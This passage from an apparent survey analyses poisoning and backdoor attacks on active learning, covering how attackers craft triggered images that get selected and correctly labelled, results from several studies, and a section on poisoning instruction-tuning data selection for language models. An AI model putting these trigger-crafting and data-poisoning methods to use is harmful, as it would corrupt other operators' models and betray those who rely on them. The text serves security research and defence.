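$$\lVert f(x+\delta) - \mu \rVert + \beta\,\lVert \delta \rVert,$$

where $f$ is the feature extractor and $\mu$ is a fixed list of features, the same for all the images. The first term pulls every injected image towards the same features, and the second keeps the change hard to see. He takes equal numbers of images from each class. The result is a collision: a person sees a bird, a horse and a dog, while the head receives nearly the same numbers for all three.

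Müller and Böttinger set $\mu$ to zero throughout, partly because clean images almost never have all-zero features, so the head starts out uncertain about them. A one-layer head computes class scores $W\zeta + b$ from the features $\zeta$, and when $\zeta = 0$ only the constants $b$ remain. If these are about equal, all ten classes get about the same probability and the entropy is close to its maximum of 2.30 nats. Such a point ranks first under any of the usual uncertainty scores, as described earlier.

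When the learner gets a label for an ordinary uncertain example, it usually becomes surer about similar ones. Labelling an injected image doesn't have this effect, because the next one has the same features and a different correct label. The head can do no better than keep predicting all ten classes equally, so the remaining injected images stay at the top of the ranking until they run out.

In the experiments, the learner started with 20 clean labels and requested 500 more, choosing examples by entropy from a pool that included 500 injected ones. The data were two collections of photographs in ten classes, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and recordings of ten spoken commands. The accuracies and selection rates below are from the paper, and the last column is calculated from them.

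| Data and head | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack | Selection rate | Clean labels out of 520 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, one layer | 86.2% | 34.7% | 100% | 20 |
| STL-10, two layers | 84.4% | 70.0% | 86.0% | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, one layer | 43.2% | 26.7% | 100% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, two layers | 42.8% | 34.1% | 83.2% | 104 |
| Speech, one layer | 25.2% | 14.3% | 100% | 20 |
| Speech, two layers | 26.3% | 14.1% | 99.8% | 21 |

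Random selection would have picked 12.6% of the injected images on STL-10, 1.3% of those on CIFAR-10 and 1.6% of the injected recordings. The paper emphasises the fall from 86.2% to 34.7%, which is by far the largest of the six. With a second layer, accuracy on the same data fell by only 14 points. The speech classifiers had little accuracy to lose, because they were poor to begin with and guessing would score about 10%.

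The last column suggests that the attack lowered accuracy by using up labels that would otherwise have gone to clean examples. Where the attack took every new label, the learner had only its original 20 clean ones to learn from. Where 70 or 84 of the new labels went to clean images, it lost much less accuracy. On speech, the two-layer head got only one extra clean label and did no better under attack than the one-layer head. This is consistent with the formula from the previous section, in which the change that a labelled example makes to the weights is proportional to its features, so an example whose features are all zero leaves the weights unchanged. The collisions in the experiment were close but not exact, so the injected images may have done some direct harm too. Müller and Böttinger don't report the accuracy after the first 20 labels, which would show how much.

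If most of the harm comes from lost labels, the size of the attack matters a great deal. The 500 injected examples equalled the whole budget of new labels, so an attacker who injected only 50 could have used up at most a tenth of it. Making the examples takes little compute, though. Each took one to two minutes on a laptop processor, so 500 would take between 10 and 16 hours.

The labels were correct in that each changed image kept its original's label. Müller and Böttinger simulated the labeller and did not test whether people would notice the changes, although the four pairs of images they print look nearly identical. For the head, however, the labels are contradictory, and no setting of its weights can fit them all. Blum and colleagues' limit on the overall error therefore does not apply, because it assumes that some classifier of the learner's kind is right everywhere. Without that limit,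 correctly labelled images can reduce overall accuracy, as mislabelled ones can.

The collision exists only while the feature extractor stays fixed. When Müller and Böttinger trained the extractor together with the head, it learned to tell the injected images apart and the attack had no effect. They don't regard this as a satisfactory defence, because ResNet50 has more than 25 million parameters, too many to train safely on a few hundred labels. By the time the learner has collected enough labels, the attacker may already have used up much of the budget.

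## Backdoors that must pass both the selection rule and the human labeller

Müller and Böttinger assumed that labellers would notice nothing odd about their injected images, whereas Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021), in *Double-Cross Attacks*, paid workers to label theirs. Their attack installs a backdoor without changing overall accuracy, so each injected image has to help train the backdoor as well as use up a label.

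The paper's example is a classifier that blocks racist advertisements. The attacker uploads harmless ads that all carry the same faint pattern. The classifier has low confidence on them, so the system sends them to human labellers, who mark them as acceptable. After retraining, the model associates the pattern with acceptable ads. The attacker can then add it to as many racist ads as he likes.

Every image injected in Double-Cross belongs to the target class, so the label the attacker wants is correct. The harmless ads really are acceptable, although Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe the labellers as misled. Mendez (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning*, therefore classes Double-Cross as a clean-label attack. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues reserve that term for attacks in which every submitted image enters training without having to pass a selection rule.

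The attacker is an outsider who can submit unlabelled images and query the model. He doesn't know its architecture or parameters and can't interfere with the labelling. He knows the selection rule with grey-box access but not with black-box access. The learner is stream-based and requests a label for any image whose margin is below 0.3.

### Three aims that conflict

For the backdoor to work, the learner must select the injected image, a human labeller must give it the target label, and the model must learn to associate the trigger with that label.

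An image designed for only one or two of these aims tends to fail another. Heavy noise lowers the model's confidence, so the learner selects the image, but a labeller may not recognise what it shows. If a photo of a cat has a small black square in the corner, a labeller would still recognise the cat, and a model can easily learn to associate the square with a class. But the model would probably still classify the image as a cat with high confidence, so the learner would discard it.

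The attacker could also calculate a separate, nearly invisible change for each image, as evasion attacks do, to bring it close to the boundary. Those images would pass both the selection rule and the labeller. But the changes would share no pattern, so the model would learn nothing the attacker could use on other images later.

Double-Cross addresses the third aim by putting the same trigger on every injected image. The attacker must then find one pattern that is hard to see and makes the model unsure about many different images. Plain noise works only moderately well, with an attack success rate of about 60% when it was about as hard to see as a learned trigger.

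### How the generator finds a trigger

The attacker trains a second neural network, the generator, to turn random numbers into candidate triggers. The attacker adds each candidate to images of the target class and gives that candidate a penalty, and the generator learns to produce triggers with lower penalties.

The first penalty is for visibility and depends on the trigger's overall size, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. If the size falls outside a permitted range, the candidate is penalized for that alone, and the attacker doesn't use a query on it. The range also has a lower limit, because otherwise the generator could learn to produce no trigger at all.

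If the size is acceptable, the second penalty depends on the model's response. With grey-box access, the penalty is proportional to the margin, which the learner also uses to select images. The generator therefore learns patterns that bring images of the target class close to the boundary.

The attacker adds up the visibility penalties across a batch of images but averages the selection penalties. An image that the learner ignores does little harm to the attack, since the attacker can submit another, but a single conspicuous image could alert a labeller.

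With black-box access, the attacker can't calculate the margin, so he uses a cruder test and penalizes any candidate that the model still classifies correctly. He does this because a model is probably not very confident about an image it gets wrong.

This is only a rough guide to selection. Suppose the image shows a Rottweiler:

| Probability of "Rottweiler" | Highest other probability | Margin | Black-box penalty | Selected at 0.3? |
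|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | No | Yes |
| 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.93 | No | No |

The first image receives a penalty even though the learner would select it, and the third receives no penalty even though the learner would discard it. But the test doesn't depend on any particular selection rule, so an attacker can use it without knowing the rule.

It may also help with the third aim. In the logistic-regression formula given earlier, a labelled example changes the model more when the gap between its label and the prediction is larger. An image of the target class that the model misclassifies and a person then labels correctly therefore changes the model more than one the model already gets right. This also means that the black-box trigger starts out as evidence against the target class, so if triggered inputs end up in that class after retraining,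 the retraining is the likely cause.

### Why a stronger trigger works better at test time

The trigger only has to be faint in the images that the attacker wants added to the training set. After training, the attacker can scale up the trigger's pixel values before adding it to the inputs he wants misclassified, because no selection rule or labeller checks those inputs.

A linear model shows why strengthening the trigger at test time raises the attack success rate. Suppose that, after training, the trigger at its original strength adds 2 to the log-odds of the target class. An image from another class starts at log-odds of −5, a probability of 0.7%. The trigger raises this to −3, or 4.7%. At three times the strength, the trigger adds 6, which raises the log-odds to 1 and the probability to 73%. Neural networks aren't linear, but Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues found the same tendency in theirs.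 They trained one ImageNet model on triggers at 2.5 times the generator's original output and tested it at 2.5, 5 and 7.5 times.

An attack success rate therefore means little unless the strength of the test trigger is also given. For the two collections of smaller images, the paper made the trigger 1.5 times as strong in the test as in training, and kept its size below 16% of the clean image's on average. How much stronger a real attacker could make the trigger depends on who sees the image. Someone placing a racist ad, for example, needs it to stay readable but may not mind a little visible noise.

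### Results on three image collections

The experiments covered 30 target classes from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN. ImageNet contains about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and SVHN contains house numbers cropped from street photographs, with one class for each digit. All the models had finished their ordinary training before the attack began, so the attacker could influence them only through retraining.

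The paper's headline result is an attack success rate of over 90%, with no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. That rate doesn't hold for all three datasets, because the averages for CIFAR-10 and SVHN are much lower. The shares in the table are calculated from the paper's counts, and a pass means one round of retraining on the whole training set.

| | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Over 90% | 67.7% | 48.1% |
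| Retraining passes | Usually 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Injected images trained on per pass | 778 | 28 | 283 |
| Share of the training set | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.4% |
| Share of the target class | 61% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

The ImageNet count comes from one grey-box attack with Rottweilers as the target class. The CIFAR-10 and SVHN figures come from black-box attacks and are averaged over all ten classes. Success varied between classes. On CIFAR-10 it was 85% for aeroplanes and 68% for deer, and on SVHN it was 67% for the digit 1 and 53% for the digit 2.

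The table isn't a fair comparison of grey-box and black-box access because the images and the number of passes also differ. On ImageNet, where the paper tested both, keeping the black-box trigger faint reduced the attack's success. The paper also found that good triggers were harder to make for small images. The main settings were tuned on a single CIFAR-10 class, cats, and reused for all the others, so more tuning might have raised the lower averages.

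The last two rows give very different impressions of the ImageNet attack. The paper emphasises that injected images made up less than 0.1% of the training data. But an ImageNet class has only about 1,280 images on average, so the 778 injected images equal about 61% of an average class. The trigger would appear on a large share of the Rottweiler images and on no others, which makes it a very useful clue for a model learning to recognise Rottweilers. I think the share of the target class is a better measure of how hard the attack is than the share of the whole training set.

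The same difference can confuse comparisons between studies. Mendez reports that poisoning rates in these experiments range from 0.1% on ImageNet to 4.2% on SVHN, but the ImageNet rate is a share of the whole training set, while the SVHN rate is a share of one class.

Mendez also describes two features of the set-up that affect how realistic it is. The attacker first put the trigger on every image of the target class, and each poisoned image replaced its clean original in the training data. An outsider can't remove the originals. If they had stayed, the model would have been trained on more Rottweilers without the trigger, so the trigger would have been less useful for recognising the breed.

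If the attacker did start with every image of the class, the last row of the table is also the selection rate. In that case, the learner selected about 61% of the triggered Rottweilers but only 0.6% of the triggered CIFAR-10 images, or 28 out of 5,000 in each pass. One likely reason for the low CIFAR-10 rate is that the model had already trained on these images, so its predictions for most of them were very confident. New photographs might be selected more often. Still, an attacker with a selection rate of 0.6% has to submit many images, and someone may notice the volume before the trigger.

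### Smaller batches and repeated retraining

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested how few images the attack needed by limiting the number of triggered Rottweilers that entered a single pass. Success fell with fewer images but was still fairly high with 512. It was higher when they added 256 new images in each of two passes than when they added all 512 at once. An attacker who can wait therefore doesn't need a large batch, and small batches are less likely to attract attention.

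The attacker can also use a fainter trigger and make up for it with more passes. In an attack on toy terriers, another ImageNet class, a fainter training trigger reached high success rates as the number of passes grew to 14.

In each pass the model trained on far more clean images than triggered ones, yet the backdoor still grew stronger. But the attacker kept supplying new triggered images, so we can't tell from these runs how quickly the backdoor would fade over later rounds of labelling if he stopped.

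The attack's success rate did not consistently rise or fall with network size. The CIFAR-10 experiments covered four versions of the same network design, with between 20 and 56 layers, and used a separately trained generator for each. The success rate was 82% on the smallest network, 78% on the largest, and 73% and 64% on the two in between.

### The test with paid workers

All of these experiments simulated the labeller. In June 2020, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested that part of the attack on Amazon SageMaker, a commercial machine-learning platform. Its labelling service uses active learning and sends the selected images to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They attacked their own ImageNet model to avoid affecting other customers, and their university's ethics board approved the study.

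Three workers labelled each of 1,000 images, choosing one of five classes or "unsure". The images came in two sets of 500, one with grey-box triggers and the other with black-box triggers, and each set had 100 images per class. In three of the classes (recreational vehicles, Rottweilers and crayfish), 35 of the 100 images carried the trigger. The other two, hummingbirds and great grey owls, had only clean images. In line with Amazon's guidelines, the instructions did not mention malicious images. All 3,000 labels came back in less than an hour.

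SageMaker selected every triggered image. This was almost certain in advance, because its default setting selects images with a margin below 0.5, and the attacker had made the triggered images for the same model with a stricter limit of 0.3. The result still shows that a commercial service used margin sampling by default, with a limit easier to meet than the one in the simulations.

In human labelling, 206 of the 210 triggered images (98.1%) received the label the attacker wanted, and 99.1% of clean images received the correct one. The other four triggered images were all crayfish marked "unsure", three of them with the black-box trigger. At the error rate for clean images, about two of the 210 would have failed anyway, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

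This solves a problem for the attacker that the blended digits in *Adversarial Learning* left open. A blend of a 5 and a 6 may have no correct label, but a Rottweiler with faint noise over it is still a Rottweiler, and people label it as one. The test is especially useful because other studies of these attacks tend to assume the labels instead of collecting them from people. Zhi and colleagues, for example, also simulated theirs.

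### What the workers were asked to do

The test shows that ordinary labelling doesn't stop the attack, but the workers may still have seen the trigger. They had to say what each image showed, so someone who noticed strange noise on a picture of a crayfish would still have been right to answer "crayfish". The pattern is visible in an enlarged image in the paper. A worker looking for tampering might have found some of it, particularly as about a fifth of the images in each set carried a trigger.

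Training workers to look for triggers is hard because someone has to describe the pattern to them and the attacker can change it. A simpler precaution would be to let workers report any image that looks altered. The experiment does not show how often they would do so.

The classes were also easy to tell apart. Faint noise is unlikely to make anyone confuse a Rottweiler with an owl, but it could matter more if the options were two similar breeds of dog, or if the label depended on a small detail in a medical scan. More labellers might then answer "unsure" or choose the wrong class, and the attacker would lose more poisoned images.

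The test also did not measure the whole attack at once. The workers' labels show that the images would have entered training, but the researchers inferred the effect on the model from their simulations. That inference seems fairly safe, since the simulations used correct labels and the workers' labels were nearly the same. It is less clear what would have happened before the labelling. Because the victim was the researchers' own model, no independent operator could limit queries, check where the images came from or become suspicious of hundreds of similar uploads. The generator could need up to about 520,000 queries, which many operators would probably notice.

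SageMaker also weakened human review by labelling the images that failed the selection rule with the model's own confident predictions and using them in the next round of training. The paper points out that an attacker could therefore design a trigger that makes the model confident in the target label, so that no person would check the image. This feature could also strengthen an existing backdoor. If the model confidently classified a racist ad with the trigger as acceptable, the ad would go into the training set with that false label.

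## Selection rules and network types compared under attack

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues attacked a learner that used only one selection rule, which picks samples whose margin is below a fixed limit. Zhi and colleagues tested the same backdoor attack on learners using random selection and each of the three uncertainty scores, so their results show how much the choice of rule matters. As in Double-Cross, every image they inject belongs to the target class and keeps its correct label. Their attacker has white-box access to the current model just before the learner selects from newly arrived data.

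### How the attacker makes his images

The attacker ranks the pool by entropy, then looks through it from the most uncertain image down and keeps those in his target class until he has as many as he wants to inject. To find 50 such images in a pool with ten equally common classes, he would have to look at about 500.

To offset the certainty that the trigger can add, the attacker runs a genetic search, which makes random variants of an image, keeps the best one and varies it again. Each step of the search has three parts:

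1. Make 100 variants of the image by adding noise, blurring it, or changing its brightness and contrast.
2. Add the trigger to every variant and calculate the entropy of the model's prediction.
3. Keep the variant with the highest entropy, remove its trigger and start the next step from it.

He injects the highest-entropy version that the search finds. Fifteen steps for 50 images take about 75,000 predictions. The search uses only the predicted probabilities, so grey-box access would be enough for that part.

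Zhi and colleagues tested two existing triggers. One is a sinusoidal signal, which lays smooth stripes over the whole image. The other combines a small patch with a calculated perturbation that makes the image harder to classify. They describe the stripes as invisible to people, but the stripes change pixel values by up to 50, about a fifth of the range if the scale is the usual 0 to 255. They simulated the labeller, so no person checked whether the stripes were visible.

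### A pool of images that the model gets wrong

The experiments simulate a deployed model receiving unfamiliar data. Zhi and colleagues trained each model on a standard training set and built the pool from the test set. They corrupted each test image in one of 19 ways, at a random severity, and repeated this until the model misclassified the image. The learner then labelled 1% of this pool in each of ten rounds.

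The experiments used LeNet-5, a small early network, on Fashion-MNIST (greyscale images of clothing); ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10; and MobileNetV2, a compact network, on SVHN. Each class was the target in turn, and the results are averages over the ten classes and three runs.

In this pool, the injected images compete with images that the model already finds difficult, so they are probably less likely to be selected than in an ordinary pool. But each selected image probably helps the attacker more because, as with the black-box trigger in Double-Cross, a correct label on a misclassified image has a larger effect on the model.

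Because the model is wrong about every image in the pool, any label corrects a mistake, which also removes much of the reason for using active learning. In the CIFAR-10 attack described next, the learner reached 57.8% accuracy on clean images from the pool with random selection and 55.2% with entropy selection. On Fashion-MNIST, selection by uncertainty scores was two or three points better than random selection. The operator in these experiments therefore gained very little from the selection rules that helped the attacker.

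### Four rules on CIFAR-10

The table gives results for the stripe trigger on CIFAR-10, where injected images make up 0.5% of the pool. The selection rates cover all ten rounds.

| Selection rule | Selection rate, no search | Selection rate, 15 steps | Attack success, no search | Attack success, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6% | 8.6% | 14.6% | 16.4% |
| Entropy | 29.1% | 89.4% | 29.7% | 43.7% |
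| Margin | 14.6% | 35.5% | 21.0% | 30.0% |
| Least confidence | 28.5% | 95.8% | 27.1% | 48.2% |

A model without a backdoor would have an average attack success rate of 10% here, because it assigns each test input to exactly one of the ten classes and the rate is averaged over all ten possible targets. This assumes that the test includes inputs that really belong to the target class, as the results for the patch trigger on SVHN, given below, suggest. With random selection, the attack success rate was therefore only about six points above this baseline, compared with 20 for margin, 34 for entropy and 38 for least confidence.

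Most of the benefit came from the first five steps of the search. With entropy selection, those steps raised the attack success rate from 29.7% to 43.6%. Ten more steps raised the selection rate from 75.9% to 89.4% but did not change the attack success rate.

With 15 search steps, the backdoor already worked on 41.2% of test inputs after the first round of entropy selection. Over the next nine rounds, the learner selected almost no more injected images, and the success rate drifted between 41% and 47%. That drift roughly indicates the noise in these figures, so the 4.5-point gap between entropy and least confidence may not mean much. The gap between either of them and margin is too large for noise to explain.

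Zhi and colleagues compare these rates with an estimated "upper bound" of 46.0%, which they got by forcing every injected image into the first round. This is the result of another training run, not a mathematical bound, and the rate for least confidence exceeded it. The 46.0% figure is also the same for every number of search steps, which suggests that the forced images had not been through the search. It is better read as a benchmark for what the attack achieves when selection is no obstacle, and by that standard entropy and least confidence barely hinder the attack.

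They also report a correlation of 0.698 between the selection rate and the attack success rate. The values in their appendix give a correlation above 0.9, mostly because the four rules differ so much.

### Why a search on entropy does less against margin sampling

The attacker searched for high entropy whichever selection rule the learner used. Spreading probability over more classes raises both entropy and the least-confidence score, but it can leave a fairly wide gap between the top two classes.

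Take an altered image and a clean one from a ten-class pool:

| Predicted probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Least confidence | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered: 0.24, 0.16, and 0.075 for each of eight others | 2.19 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Clean: 0.50, 0.49, and 0.01 shared by eight others | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Entropy and least confidence rank the altered image far ahead, while margin sampling prefers the clean one.

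Flattening the probabilities does help somewhat. The second-largest of $K$ probabilities is at least the average of all those below the first, so the margin can't exceed

$$p_{(1)} - \frac{1-p_{(1)}}{K-1}.$$

For the altered image, this limit is about 0.16. But the learner takes only the top 1% of the pool in each round, so if the pool's margins were spread evenly between 0 and 1, an image would need a margin below 0.01 to be selected. The search moves images near the decision boundary but not close enough to ensure selection, which fits the modest rise in selection rate from 14.6% to 35.5%. On Fashion-MNIST, margin sampling's selection rate after the same search was 11.8%, barely above the 9.4% for random selection.

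In these results, an attacker who guesses the wrong score loses a good part of the advantage. Margin sampling may still be no safer, because an attacker who knows the rule can search for a small margin instead, as the generator in Double-Cross did.

### The 94% headline and the second trigger

Zhi and colleagues report attack success rates of up to 94% in their abstract. The next table shows the results behind that figure, for the stripe trigger with 1% of the pool injected and 15 search steps. Selection rates are in brackets.

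| Data and network | Random | Entropy | Margin | Least confidence | All forced into first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-5 | 21.6% (10.1%) | 34.2% (79.7%) | 27.0% (11.5%) | 34.8% (76.0%) | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 19.9% (9.4%) | 48.1% (73.6%) | 38.1% (27.0%) | 52.2% (82.0%) | 60.3% |
| SVHN, MobileNetV2 | 84.4% (11.0%) | 94.0% (86.2%) | 90.6% (23.6%) | 94.1% (88.6%) | 94.3% |

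The 94% attack success rate is from SVHN, where the attack succeeded 84.4% of the time even with random selection. The paper's introduction includes a 43% improvement over random selection in the same sentence as the 94%, but the improvement in this setting is about ten points. The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence that the selection rule matters, because entropy and least confidence more than doubled the attack success rate compared with random selection, and margin nearly doubled it.

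The CIFAR-10 figures in the two tables also show diminishing returns. Doubling the injected images from 50 to 100 raised the number that entropy selected from about 45 to 74, but the attack success rate rose only from 43.7% to 48.1%.

The patch trigger did worse, but the paper is inconsistent about where. Its text says that a graph showing about 10% success is for CIFAR-10, while the caption says SVHN. The appendix supports the caption. On SVHN the patch trigger averaged between 9.9% and 10.2% under every rule, even when all the injected images were forced into the first round, so no backdoor formed. On CIFAR-10 it reached 34.9% under least confidence. (The appendix has an error of its own. At 0.5% it prints identical SVHN selection rates for the two triggers, so at least one set must be wrong.)

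Zhi and colleagues conclude that the patch trigger is ineffective in active learning, which seems too strong for CIFAR-10. When every injected image was forced into the first round, the patch succeeded on 66.6% of test inputs and the stripes on 60.3%. The bigger problem for the patch is that fewer of its images are selected. If the trigger made no difference, about 10% of the injected images should be selected, because the attacker takes 100 images from roughly the 1,000 most uncertain and the learner selects 100. Without the search, entropy sampling selected 11.9% of the striped images in the first round but only 3.0% of the patched ones.

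The search raised the patched images' selection rate to 73.9%, yet the attack succeeded on only 33.8% of inputs, about half the rate with forced selection. One possible reason is that the patch relies on a perturbation that pushes the image towards a wrong class, so the model has to use the patch to learn the right one. A search for high entropy would favour variants on which that perturbation works badly, making the images easier to select but less useful for the attack.

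Success rates also varied by target class. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 pool injected, the stripes succeeded on more than half of test inputs for over half of the classes, and on over 70% for some. Aeroplanes had the highest rate with the stripes, and birds had the highest with the patch. Some of this variation may not come from poisoning. If stripes already make a clean model more likely to predict "aeroplane", that class will have a high rate without any backdoor. The paper gives no rates for an unpoisoned model to compare against.

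Each network used a different data set, so the differences between rows in the table could come from the network or the data. The SVHN pool is also larger, so the same percentage gave the attacker more images.

### Three networks on three data sets

Mendez separated the two by training each of three networks on each of three data sets. The smallest network had two convolutional layers and about half a million parameters. The others were ResNet-18, with 11 million, and Inception-v3, with 22 million. The data sets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, which has 39,209 pictures of traffic signs in 43 classes. The learner began with about 2% of the data labelled and always selected by least confidence, taking 500, 1,000 or 1,500 images in each of up to 15 rounds.

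Unlike in the previous experiments, the attacker acts after the learner has selected its images. He adds a trigger to 1% or 5% of them and, in the main experiment, changes the labels of those altered images to his target class. This would be possible for someone inside a labelling contractor, but not for an outsider who can only add to the pool. The experiment therefore tests what happens after selection, not whether the selection rule would pick altered images.

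The thesis compares "certainty-based", "uncertainty-based" and random poisoning. These terms describe which of the already selected images the attacker alters, not how the learner selects them. The table shows attack success rates with 1,500 images per round and 5% altered, averaged over three simple triggers (two sizes of white square and a small checkerboard). The last column gives the accuracy lost on clean inputs when the attacker altered the most certain images.

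| Network and data | Most certain altered | Random | Most uncertain altered | Accuracy lost, most certain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 99.4% | 99.5% | 97.7% | 0.1 |
| Small network, GTSRB | 95.1% | 96.3% | 94.9% | 3.5 |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 72.8% | 33.1% | 9.0 |
| ResNet-18, MNIST | 97.5% | 91.4% | 19.4% | 18.2 |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 94.6% | 79.1% | 45.5% | 66.3 |
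| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 80.5% | 18.7% | 7.2% | 32.0 |
| Inception-v3, MNIST | 90.4% | 69.5% | 84.2% | 1.4 |
| Inception-v3, GTSRB | 54.6% | 65.4% | 72.1% | 8.7 |
| Inception-v3, CIFAR-10 | 91.8% | 64.7% | 53.8% | 1.4 |

Altering the most certain images usually worked best. Mendez suggests that the model learns such images more firmly, while uncertain ones are noisy and carry the trigger less well. The false labels offer a more specific explanation. If a clear picture of a cat is labeled "ship", only the trigger supports the label, so the model has to use the trigger to fit it. If the picture is ambiguous, the model can fit the false label by moving its boundary slightly and may learn little about the trigger. A false label on a confidently classified image also changes the model more, as the logistic-regression formula showed.

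When the labels are correct, the same reasoning favours uncertain images, because the model can classify a clear picture of a ship as "ship" without relying on a trigger. The uncertain images used by Zhi and colleagues suited their attack for this reason, and also because active learning would seldom select an outsider's images if the model already classified them confidently.

The last column weakens some of these results. ResNet-18 lost 66 points of clean accuracy on traffic signs and 32 on CIFAR-10, although Mendez describes the loss as minimal. A model that assigns almost everything to the target class gets a high attack success rate even if it has not learned the trigger. The ResNet-18 figures for the most certain images therefore probably reflect both a backdoor and severe damage to the classifier, which its operator would notice. Inception-v3 on CIFAR-10 is clearer evidence, since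 the attack succeeded on 91.8% of inputs and clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

### Are small networks more exposed?

When images were chosen at random, the attack success rate was highest against the small network on all three data sets. ResNet-18 was more resistant than Inception-v3 on CIFAR-10, but less resistant on MNIST and traffic signs. Mendez attributes ResNet-18's resistance partly to its depth and its skip connections, which carry signals past some of the layers.

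Slow learning could instead explain much of the larger networks' apparent resistance. After training on the initial labels, the small network classified 38.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, ResNet-18 22.8% and Inception-v3 14.1%, where guessing would give 10%. Each round added only five passes over the labelled data. A large network that has barely begun to learn the classes has probably not learned much about the trigger either, and its resistance might disappear with more training. Testing this would require comparing the networks at equal clean accuracy.

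The dataset affected the attack's success more clearly than the network did. With 500 images per round and 1% of them altered at random, the attack on the small network succeeded on 93.1% of MNIST inputs and 9.0% of CIFAR-10 inputs. This amounts to five poisoned images per round, or 75 by the end, though the thesis describes it as five poisoned samples. Mendez points out that MNIST digits are simple and alike, so a small square in the corner stands out as a feature, while photographs contain many other patterns to learn.

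The data sets ranked differently by attack success when the labels had to stay correct, which meant the attacker could alter only selected images that already belonged to the target class. The trigger was WaNet, which slightly warps the image. With up to 5% of each round's images altered, the attack on the small network succeeded for 95.1% of MNIST inputs, 92.5% of CIFAR-10 inputs and 43.7% of traffic signs. For ResNet-18 the figures were 60.5%, 91.0% and 27.4%.

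The selection rule explains part of this. Among 1,500 selected traffic signs, an average class has about 35 images, fewer than half of the 75 that the attacker wanted to alter. With ResNet-18 on MNIST, the learner selected fewer target-class images in later rounds, so the attacker had fewer to alter. An attacker who can't change labels depends on the selection rule even if he has access to the selected data.

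Mendez also hid the trigger by splitting it into pieces and adding one piece per round, then showing all the pieces together at test time. With 5% of the images altered, the split trigger worked on more than 93% of inputs for the small network on every data set. In the text of the thesis, Mendez ranks the undivided trigger above the split one and a gradually strengthened trigger below it, but the tables give identical figures for the undivided and strengthened triggers, so they can't be used to compare those two.

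### Poisoning before or after selection

In a final experiment, Mendez compared the attacker who alters selected images with one who alters the pool before selection. Both attacked the small network, and the learner labelled 1,500 images in each of 15 rounds. The table gives the attack success rates for the warping trigger.

| Data | 1%, before selection | 1%, after selection | 5%, before selection | 5%, after selection |
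|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| GTSRB | 62.8% | 86.5% | 89.6% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.0% | 89.3% | 75.1% | 98.2% |

Poisoning images after selection was more effective than poisoning the pool in every comparison. Every image altered after selection enters training, and the same number enters in each round from the first. Images altered in the pool enter only when the learner selects them, so some enter late and others never do. Pool poisoning also gave less stable results. With LIRA, a trigger that adds faint optimised noise, raising the poisoned share of the MNIST pool from 1% to 5% lowered the attack success rate from 86.8% to 62.2%.

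The percentages have different bases, but this matters less than it seems. On CIFAR-10, 1% of the pool is 474 images, while 1% of each round's selection totals 225 images over the whole run. The learner eventually labelled 22,500 images, or 47% of the pool, so a rule that neither favoured nor avoided the altered images would also have picked about 225 of the 474. The thesis does not report how many the learner actually picked. The attacker who poisons the pool may have had fewer images selected, or had them selected too late.

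This experiment is also a poor test of how uncertainty sampling affects the attacker's share, because the learner labels nearly half of its pool and the share could at most double. The attacker also did nothing to make the rule more likely to select his images. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Zhi and colleagues, where the learner labelled 10% of the pool and the attacker searched for high entropy, the attack came within about two points of the result for forced selection. Most of the advantage of acting after selection can therefore disappear when the attacker knows the model and prepares his images for its selection rule.

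### Selecting training data for language models

Developers of language models also use a model's scores to choose training data. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (2026) tests attacks on systems that pick the most useful examples from a large set of instructions and answers. The examples arrive with their answers and no labeller checks them, so this isn't quite active learning, and the attacker only has to make poisoned examples score high enough to be selected.

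One of the scores, IFD, ranks examples by how little the instruction helps the model predict the answer, so it resembles an uncertainty score. When the system kept the top 5% by IFD, a measure of the attack's strength for false facts rose from 2.84 to 5.12 to 7.04 as the scoring model became stronger. This measure appears to be the factor by which selection multiplies the poisoned examples' share of the data. If so, its maximum at 5% would be 20, by the formula given earlier. A stronger scoring model therefore didn't protect the data, and seems to have been easier to exploit.

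### The attacks by model type

No study has run the same attack on naive Bayes, a support vector machine and a neural network, so readers can't use the table to rank the three. Research on the older classifiers covers attacks meant to lower accuracy and waste labels, while most research on neural networks covers attacks meant to plant backdoors.

| Model | Study | Attacker's aim | Selection rule | Result |
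|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Zhao and colleagues | Waste labels | Most informative examples | Less benefit from each label |
| Support vector machine | Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues | Lower accuracy | Nearest to the boundary | Depends on labelling mistakes |
| Support vector machine | *Adversarial Learning* | Slow down learning | Nearest to the boundary | Brief harm with two features, longer with 784 |
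| Small classifier on a fixed pre-trained network | Müller and Böttinger | Lower accuracy | Entropy | Accuracy 9 to 52 points lower |
| Image networks | Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues | Backdoor | Margin below a limit | 48% to over 90% attack success, by data set |
| LeNet-5, ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 | Zhi and colleagues | Backdoor | Random, entropy, margin, least confidence | 10% to 94% attack success |
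| Small convolutional network, ResNet-18, Inception-v3 | Mendez | Backdoor | Least confidence | Under 10% to 100% attack success, mostly with poisoning after selection |
| Language models | *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* | False facts and insecure code, among others | IFD and other usefulness scores | Stronger attack with a stronger scoring model |

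## What the attacker must know about the boundary

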